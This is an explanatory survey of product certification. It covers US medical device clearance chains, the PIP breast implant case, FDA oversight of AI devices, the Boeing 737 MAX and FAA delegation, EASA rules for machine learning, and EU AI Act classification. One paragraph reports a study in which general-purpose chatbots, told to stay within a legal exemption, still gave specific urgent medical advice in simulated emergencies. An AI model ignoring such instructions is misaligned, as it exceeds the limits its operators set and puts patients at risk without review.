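A device cleared through 510(k) can serve as the predicate for the next one, so a long chain of clearances may rest on very little evidence, a weakness that recall rates do not capture. If each new mesh is 2% weaker than its predicate, a difference too small for a routine test to detect, the mesh will be a third weaker than the original after 20 generations, even though each one was found equivalent to its predicate.

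*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces such chains for surgical meshes, the synthetic sheets used to support weakened tissue. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants. Two were on sale before the 1976 law, six had no summary in the FDA's public database, and the other three had summaries that mentioned laboratory tests without giving results. None had public clinical data. The FDA's confidential files may hold more, but an outside doctor could not have checked the basis for any of these chains.

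A recall does not automatically break a chain of predicates. Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, a mesh for treating incontinence, in 1999, after the FDA had already accepted it as a predicate for a competitor's product. The FDA later moved mesh implanted through the vagina to repair pelvic organ prolapse into class III, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling it because they had not shown that it was safe and effective. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) found that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious type of recall were about six times as likely as other devices to undergo one themselves.

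Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) compared the American and European systems in the *BMJ*. They followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that entered the EU market between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the US (14%). After adjusting for differences between the devices, the study found that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for those approved first in the EU (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

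This is the best direct comparison available, and it suggests that the European route let through more devices that later caused problems. But companies chose where to launch first, and if they sent their less mature products to Europe because it required less evidence, that choice explains some of the gap. European patients also got the good devices sooner, a benefit that alert counts don't measure. All the devices predate the MDR, which tightened the rules partly because of the scandal described next.

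### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. Its notified body, the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland, examined the design file and audited PIP's quality system under the EU directive then in force. The file described an approved medical-grade gel, and the quality system was supposed to ensure that PIP made every implant to that design. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never tested an implant or examined the company's business records.

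PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. Before each audit, staff hid the evidence. TÜV Rheinland did not compare the amount of approved gel PIP had bought with the number of implants it had sold, a check that would have exposed the shortfall. In March 2010, in response to reports of unusually frequent ruptures, inspectors from the French device authority went to the factory and found the unapproved gel. France took the implants off the market that month.

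By then some 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. A British review led by Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the National Health Service, concluded in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel was toxic. A French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive had required of TÜV Rheinland. The court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held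 that the body's involvement was meant to protect patients, and it left the conditions for compensation to national law.

Under the ruling, the duty to investigate depends on evidence that an undemanding audit is unlikely to produce. Evidence from outside the audit can help. In 2000 an FDA inspection found serious manufacturing faults in PIP's saline-filled implants, and the agency published a warning letter. The letter concerned a different product and would not have revealed the gel, but it was a reason to examine the factory more closely.

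National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, while an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. An audit that relies on the manufacturer's documents gives little protection if the manufacturer falsifies them.

### Assessors whom the maker chooses and pays

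The arrangement gives any notified body a reason to be lenient, because a maker that expects trouble can take its business elsewhere. The PIP case does not show that TÜV Rheinland overlooked problems to keep a client. Let *V* be the profit the body expects from keeping the client, *p* the chance that a lax certificate later comes to light, and *L* the body's loss if it does. Leniency is more profitable when *V* is greater than *p* × *L*. If the client is worth €1 million over ten years and the chance of exposure is 1%, strictness is more profitable only if the loss would exceed €100 million.

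The best evidence on this incentive comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with several hundred factories. Half kept the usual system, in which each factory hired and paid its auditor. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Assessing a device also takes more judgement than reading a smokestack's emissions, so it is harder to catch a lenient assessor by repeating the work.

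The MDR still lets the maker choose and pay its notified body, but adds safeguards. A maker may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused. A body may not tie its assessors' pay to the results of their assessments. As a rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same maker for more than three years in a row. The body must visit unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. For class III devices, it must also check, where relevant, that the quantity of critical materials matches the number of finished products, a comparison that would have caught PIP. National authorities supervise the bodies, and experts from the Commission and other member states join some inspections.

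Most of these rules raise *p*, the chance of exposure, but do less about *V*. Changing *V* would require assigning assessors at random or paying them centrally, as in Gujarat.

### The queue for certificates

The stricter regime also applied to devices already on sale, so thousands of products needed new certificates at about the same time. When the new rules took effect, very few bodies were designated under them, according to the reform proposal published by the Council of the EU. When the Commission asked for more time, it reported that manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates by October 2022. Its surveys of notified bodies found that a certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months. In a 2024 European Parliament debate, members heard that there were now 50 bodies for devices and another 13 for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood.

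The EU dealt with the queue mainly by extending the deadline. Many old certificates were due to become invalid by May 2024. The new end dates are 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on the risk class and subject to conditions (European Commission, 2025). The Commission had feared that critical devices would disappear from the market. The extensions kept them in supply, but they also mean that some devices certified under the pre-2021 rules will remain on sale more than a decade after the EU adopted the MDR in 2017.

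When assessment bodies are scarce, a body with a long queue has less to fear from losing a client, so it has less incentive to be lenient. But scarcity also makes it harder for authorities to withdraw a poorly performing body's designation when its clients have nowhere else to go.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform. Its evaluation had found that the rules caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks and that notified bodies applied them differently, according to Amand-Eeckhout's *Medical devices* (2026). The proposal would relax the classification of some devices, end the fixed five-year cycle of recertification, create a route for breakthrough devices and make notified bodies' timelines predictable, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*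 reports that the European Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal. The member states' health ministers reached a political agreement on their own version on 8 December 2026, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text.

The TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, objected in *Medizinprodukte* that the Commission's text would largely abolish unannounced audits. Its members sell audits, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the PIP case supports its objection. After the ministers' agreement, the association suggested lighter checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. PIP kept its certificate through eight visits, so passing audits of this kind would not be enough to prove such a record.

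### AI-enabled devices

Emergo by UL reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025. Most analyse medical images, and nearly all came through the 510(k) route. A maker can often show equivalence by running the software on stored scans and comparing its answers with those of specialists. Such a test can show that the software finds the tumours in those scans, but not that doctors using it make better decisions or that its accuracy holds up at a hospital with different scanners and patients.

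Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, looked for studies of 521 AI medical devices authorised by the FDA. They found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%), and randomised trials for only 22. Makers may have given the FDA data that they never published, so these figures reflect the evidence a hospital can check before buying better than they reflect the evidence FDA reviewers saw.

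Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the recall database. Sixty devices, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found a similar share, 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices, though over a different period. But AI devices were recalled early. About 43% of their recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. Recalls were also more common among AI devices without reported clinical validation. The early recalls suggest that some faults could have been found before release, although software makers may also notice and report errors sooner.

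AI software also changes more often than a hip implant does. Under the ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again.

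The FDA's guidance gives the example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Suppose the plan allows retraining on new data to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects at least as many real emergencies on a reserved set of test cases. Only updates that meet this condition can go straight to hospitals. If the retrained software turns out to predict instability 15 minutes in advance, the maker needs a new application to release it with that claim, however accurate it is. Doctors would use a forecast differently from an alarm, and nobody has reviewed that use.

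The procedure moves part of the review from the product to the method of changing it, and the maker itself judges whether each update has passed. The procedure's safety therefore depends on the test set. If the maker reuses the same cases for every update, it will gradually tune the software to them, and the scores will stop predicting performance on new patients. The law prevents one risk that the mesh chains illustrate, because a competitor may use only the originally authorised version as a predicate, not a version the maker has since changed under its plan.

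### Devices built on a general-purpose language model

Regulators classify software by its intended purpose, so a language model does not become a medical device merely because people ask it about their symptoms. The UK's medicines and devices regulator said in 2023 that a general-purpose model without medical claims was unlikely to qualify as a medical device, but that a product adapted for a medical purpose probably would. The company that markets the medical product is then its manufacturer and has to produce the evidence, even if another company trained the model. American law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients.

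A model can behave like a medical device even if its maker doesn't claim that it is one. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) instructed two general-purpose models to stay within the limits of the American exemption. In simulated emergencies, both still readily gave the kind of specific, urgent advice that would make a product a device if its maker had intended it. A rule based on stated purpose leaves such use outside pre-market review.

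The usual routes also fit poorly when a company does seek authorisation. A chatbot that can discuss any illness may have no convincing predicate, in which case it would probably need De Novo or PMA. No test set covers everything a patient might type. In November 2024 the FDA asked an advisory committee how to evaluate devices that use generative AI. A year later it told the same committee that it had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

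A medical device manufacturer may not control the AI model its product relies on. If the supplier replaces the model behind the same interface, the device's answers can change even though the manufacturer has changed nothing. A change control plan is of little use for updates that the manufacturer doesn't choose and isn't told about in advance. To keep the product on sale the same as the one reviewed, the manufacturer needs a fixed version of the model, or a contract that gives it notice of changes and time to repeat its tests.

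## How an aircraft design is certified, and what happens when checks are delegated

An airliner needs several approvals before it can carry passengers, and the regulator starts work on the first one years before the aircraft flies. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate. This typically takes five to eight years, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020). The manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. That arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

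### From application to certificate

The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the proposed design, including anything unusual about it, and then applies for certification. They agree on the certification basis, which is the set of rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the date of application. For the 737 MAX, this stage took about two years.

If the rules don't adequately cover a new feature, the FAA writes a special condition, a regulation for that one design. *14 C.F.R. Subpart B—Type Certificates* requires a special condition to provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. In 2007, the FAA identified the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787 as a hazard and wrote special conditions for them. It accepted Boeing's analysis, which predicted that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened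 twice, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, and the FAA grounded American 787s.

The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance for each rule, meaning the test, calculation, inspection or simulation that will show the design meets it. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) places this step before the main test phase. Inspectors check that each test article matches the drawings, since testing a different part would not show whether the design complies. The manufacturer runs ground and flight tests, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft to verify the results. The FAA issues the type certificate once the manufacturer has certified in writing that the design complies and the agency agrees.

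That certificate covers only the design. A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can reproduce the design reliably, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The design included the bolts, so a design review could not have caught the fault. Once aircraft are in service, the manufacturer must report certain defects, and the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition.

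The regulator joins during design because the choice of rules and test methods shapes the aircraft. A guide by the FAA and industry says that early involvement settles these questions more efficiently. It also gives the regulator more influence over safety, because changing a drawing in response to an objection costs much less than changing a finished prototype. But officials may find it hard to reject a method they helped to choose.

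### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities set a maximum probability for each failure according to its consequences.

| Class of failure | Typical consequence | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
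| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

European guidance explains the last figure. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The guidance assumes that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. Dividing the risk equally among them gives one per billion flight hours for each.

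Nobody can test this directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of components. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation greatly underestimates the risk if one cause, such as ice, can disable both sensors. Under the fail-safe principle, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

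These limits depend on engineers putting each failure in the right class. If they underestimate a failure's consequences, a design can meet its target and still be dangerous.

### Keeping parts of an old approval

Most new airliners are variants of older ones. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and has amended that certificate 13 times for later models, including the MAX. Under the changed-product rule, changed parts and any parts affected by the change must generally meet the current rules. Older rules can apply if the change is not significant, or if meeting the current rules would be impractical or add little to safety. Unaffected parts keep their old approval.

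The rule saves work on parts with a long service record, which is often better evidence than a new analysis. But it requires reassessing only the parts that a change affects, and not the existing parts that the change relies on. The MAX had the same angle-of-attack sensors as the previous model, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The new flight-control software did not affect the sensors, so the rule did not require reassessing them. However, the software acted on their readings, so a faulty sensor could now cause it to push the aircraft's nose down.

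The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA had followed the rule but that the rule did not adequately address interactions or accumulated changes. Every expert the Special Committee interviewed said that requiring a new type certificate would not have produced a safer aircraft. They may be right, because Boeing could have used the same assumptions about pilots in a new application. The MAX needed an assessment of the new software together with the sensors and the crew, and neither kind of application guaranteed one.

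### Why the FAA delegates

US law has let the FAA delegate certification work to private individuals since 1958. The FAA can also authorise a whole unit within a manufacturer. The manufacturer employs the unit's members, but they act for the FAA when they find that a part complies. They are therefore even closer to the manufacturer than a notified body, which also has other clients.

The case for delegation rests on capacity and expertise. The Special Committee counted about 7,500 people and organisations with delegated powers, compared with 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service. Officials who leave industry gradually lose touch with new technology, while the manufacturer's engineers work with it every day. Delegating routine findings also gives officials more time for risky or unfamiliar features. Canada and the EU delegate too. In a 2017 guide, the FAA and industry proposed gradually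 reducing the FAA's direct involvement.

Deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, so flying can be very safe under a system with extensive delegation. Training and technology also improved over those years, so the effect of delegation can't be isolated from these figures.

Manufacturers' staff are not allowed to approve special conditions, exemptions or unproven technology, so who examines a feature depends partly on whether it counts as new. The manufacturer supplies much of the information used to decide whether it does.

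### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing. At low speeds the stabiliser has to move further, so Boeing raised the limit for one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

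Boeing classified an unwanted activation as "major" in normal flight, which allows one failure in 100,000 hours. For less common flight conditions it chose "hazardous", which allows one in 10 million. Boeing assumed the aircraft would be in those conditions a thousandth of the time, so the system could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit (1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000). The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not a standard industry approach. If Boeing had chosen "catastrophic", the limit would have been one in a billion, and the fail-safe principle would have ruled out reliance on one sensor.

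The classification depended on how quickly pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would take one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The review team found no studies supporting it, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times. MCAS would move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. It could then activate again, but Boeing considered repeated activations no worse than one because it assumed that pilots would correct each one.

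The FAA initially delegated 35 of the MAX's 93 certification plans to Boeing's unit. It kept the flight controls at first but later delegated those too, including safety documents about MCAS. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. The review team thought the two versions differed enough that Boeing should have clearly highlighted MCAS to the FAA.

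FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, and the agency's flight tests included it. But Boeing scattered its descriptions of MCAS across several documents and did not update the certification plans when it extended the system to low speeds. Boeing's safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, which had only the high-speed settings, whereas the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing kept important assumptions about pilots in internal documents that the FAA did not receive. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design.

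Boeing also withheld the more direct warning that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing removed MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that set training requirements did not fully understand it. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA training evaluators about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

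On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered Boeing's customers to add emergency instructions to the flight manual, but let the MAX keep flying. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died, bringing the total to 346. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, NBC Bay Area reported.

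### What the reviews found and what Congress changed

The official reviews agreed that Boeing and the FAA had largely followed the established certification process, but disagreed about how much this counted against the process. The Special Committee called it effective and warned against dismantling delegation. The House committee's Democratic staff concluded that a system that had certified such an aircraft was fundamentally flawed, and accused the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". The House staff's account of what Boeing knew is more persuasive because they obtained some 600,000 pages of records, while the Special Committee relied mostly on briefings and interviews.

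The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved. But it found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers doing delegated work, who also had to try to resolve problems within their unit before taking them to the FAA. It believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the transport department's inspector general, found that the unit's structure did not ensure adequate independence.

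In December 2020, Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA may not delegate findings about a critical design feature until it has validated the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA must also approve the members of delegated units, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties.

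These provisions closely address the failures in the MAX case, but disclosure helps only if the FAA has enough specialists to understand what it receives. Tests of the assumptions can also go wrong; Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the MAX's recertification. The inspector general still lists the recommendation to update the changed-product rule as open.

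### Certifying machine learning

Ordinary software fails because it contains a mistake, not because it wears out like a mechanical part, so engineers do not usually assign it a failure rate. Instead, they show that they developed it with rigour that matches the harm a mistake could do. They link each requirement to specific code and tests, and reviewers can follow the links in both directions. Engineers must explain any code that matches no requirement, because it may do something nobody intended.

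A neural network does not fit this method. Engineers can write and test a requirement that a network recognise a runway from five kilometres away in light rain, but they cannot point to the part of the network that fulfils it, because training adjusts millions of numbers together. The usual check that tests have exercised every branch of the code also reveals little. The network performs nearly the same calculations on every image, so a few images can exercise almost all of the code even if the network recognises no runways.

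The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance. Its concept paper on machine learning, now in a second issue, covers applications that assist a person (Level 1) or work with a person as a team (Level 2). Under EASA's approach, the developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, then derives requirements for the training data from them. After training, the developer tests the model on separate data and tests it again once running on the aircraft's hardware. The model must stop learning before approval, so that the version in service is the one the agency assessed.

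In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this work, partly to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to each area of aviation. In a 2026 paper for a meeting of aviation authorities, EASA also asks for robustness tests, monitoring in service, and controls on how developers select and label data.

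Statistical tests cannot fully replace traceable requirements. If a network makes no mistakes on *n* independent test images, its developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 images, and showing a rate below one in a billion takes about 3 billion. The result applies only to conditions that the images represent.

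Adding a second network may help less than adding a second sensor. If two networks each misread one image in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will misread one image in a million. If they learned from similar data and half their errors coincide, both will misread one image in 2,000. A conventional program that checks the network's output is a better safeguard where engineers can specify which outputs are safe.

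At Levels 1 and 2, a person can also catch some of the network's errors. Developers need to test that safeguard with ordinary pilots who are not expecting a fault, because Boeing's untested assumption about how pilots would react made MCAS appear safe enough to rely on one sensor.

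## Which AI systems need an assessment in the EU, and by which route

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. A provider must therefore classify its system first, and nobody outside the company normally checks this classification before the system goes on sale. The criteria changed in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the criteria, but the guidelines are not binding and predate the July changes.

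The provider works through five questions:

1. Is it an AI system? If not, the Act does not apply.
2. Does the Act prohibit it? If so, no assessment can make it legal.
3. Is it a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under one of the laws in Annex I? If so, it is high-risk.
4. Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III? If the answers to this question and question 3 are both no, it is not high-risk.
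5. If it has a listed use, does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply? If not, it is high-risk.

### Definition, prohibitions and products

An AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act does not cover a spreadsheet that adds up exam marks by a fixed formula, because it makes no such inference. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

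The prohibitions cover, for example, emotion recognition at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. From 2 December 2026 they also cover systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system could easily produce such images must have adequate safeguards against producing them.

Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this test if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. According to the European Commission, using that option does not change the system's classification. A toy with an AI safety component can therefore be high-risk even if no notified body examines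 it.

The 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that makes a gas boiler more efficient is a safety component if a fault could cause a carbon monoxide leak, but software that only schedules the heating is not if a fault would just leave the house cold or raise the bill. The Commission's draft had already interpreted the old definition in much the same way, so the amendment probably adds legal certainty more than it changes the number of systems covered.

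The change for machinery is larger. The European Parliament and Council moved it from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Makers of products in Section A, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements directly. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Act leaves the requirements to the law of that sector. A camera system that stops a factory robot when someone comes too close is still a high-risk safety component, but its maker will follow machinery law. The Commission has to add requirements matching the AI Act's to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, machinery law's existing safety rules will still apply to these systems, but the new requirements will not.

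### Listed uses and the exemption

Annex III lists 25 uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice (including elections). For example, scoring the creditworthiness of individuals is a listed use, but scoring only companies is not. A provider can't avoid the classification by having a person review the output, because the review does not change the system's purpose.

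Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
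- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions an official will need.

The provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. However, the exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning systems that use personal data to evaluate characteristics such as reliability or performance at work. This rules out most tools that score individuals. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. In its view, software that labels documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" does more than a procedural task. A provider also cannot split a decision-making system into modules and exempt each one if their combined output influences decisions about individuals.

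A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the document, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 sets the route for each kind of high-risk system.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
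| 22 listed uses outside biometrics | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| 3 biometric uses: remote identification, categorisation by sensitive characteristics, emotion recognition | Annex VI or Annex VII if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards; otherwise Annex VII | Under Annex VII, a notified body or sometimes a public authority |
| Products in Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, extended to the AI Act's requirements | If the product law requires one |
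| Products in Section B, now including machinery | The sector's own law | If the sector's law requires one |

A provider of a biometric system can choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts when standards are missing. It must get an outside assessment if neither exists or if it has applied the standard only in part. It also needs one for any part of a standard that the EU has published with a restriction. Once complete standards are available, a provider that follows them will be able to put a system with any of the 25 listed uses on the market without an outside assessment.

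If a provider builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. But the Commission has to entrust the work to a notified body, which the provider pays.

For products in Section A, the AI requirements become part of the existing assessment. A manufacturer that wants to self-assess based on product standards must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Under the 2026 amendment, the provider of a system that is both a Section A product and a listed use follows the product law's procedure.

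### Three systems worked through

Software that scores job applicants' CVs and shows a recruiter the top five is high-risk, and its provider assesses it without an outside body. The software isn't part of a product under Annex I, but Annex III lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The exemption doesn't apply because the software uses personal data to predict how well people would do a job, which is profiling. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format may be exempt, because it prepares the applications without evaluating anyone.

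A remote face-identification system compares the faces of passers-by with a database to identify them without their active involvement. The Act prohibits the police from using such a system live in public places, with narrow exceptions such as a targeted search for a missing person. Most other uses are high-risk, and data-protection law may still forbid them. A company that sells the system to football stadiums to find banned fans needs a notified body unless it has fully applied the relevant standards. If the system is for the police or immigration authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place in the Annex VII procedure.

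Identity checks that people knowingly take part in are not remote identification. According to the European Commission, an airport gate does not perform remote identification if it only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo, but it does if it also searches a criminal database for the face.

A radiology triage tool might analyse brain scans and move suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's list. Such software is a medical device in its own right. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, so a notified body must assess it. The tool therefore meets both conditions of the product test, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment. If the pending reform of device law moved such software into class I, where most makers assess their own devices, the tool would no longer be high-risk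 under the product test.

### When a chatbot becomes a hiring tool

Whether a general chatbot that can rank CVs is high-risk depends on how the provider presents it, not on the ability alone. The European Commission considers that a system presented as suitable for almost anything, without consistent limits, has an intended purpose that includes the high-risk uses. To keep the system out of the high-risk category, the provider has to exclude those uses clearly in its instructions, terms and advertising. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the company's website shows managers using the chatbot to shortlist applicants.

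This approach gives providers a reason to set clear limits, but it classifies a chatbot by what its provider's documents say. Two equally capable chatbots can fall into different categories because one company wrote more careful sales material. Excluding a use in those documents also does not stop customers from pasting in CVs.

Article 25 deals with companies that change a system's use. A firm takes on a provider's duties in three situations:

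- It puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If a recruitment firm gives an ordinary chatbot a scoring scheme, connects it to a database of applicants and sells the result as a candidate-ranking service, it changes the chatbot's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The firm must then carry out the Annex VI assessment, even though another company trained the model and built the chatbot. It is less clear whether an employer that occasionally pastes CVs into a chatbot has changed the chatbot's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

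The original company is no longer the provider of the adapted system, but it must normally help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council specified in 2026 that this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. Companies that fail to help can face fines. But the duty does not apply if the original company clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore use the same statement to stay out of the high-risk category and avoid having to help the recruitment firm.

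Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. A firm planning a hiring product should get that agreement before it builds anything. Otherwise, it may lack the evidence for its own assessment.

### New dates and designs already on sale

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The European Parliament and Council attributed the change to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

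Systems already on sale have a grace period with no general end date. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

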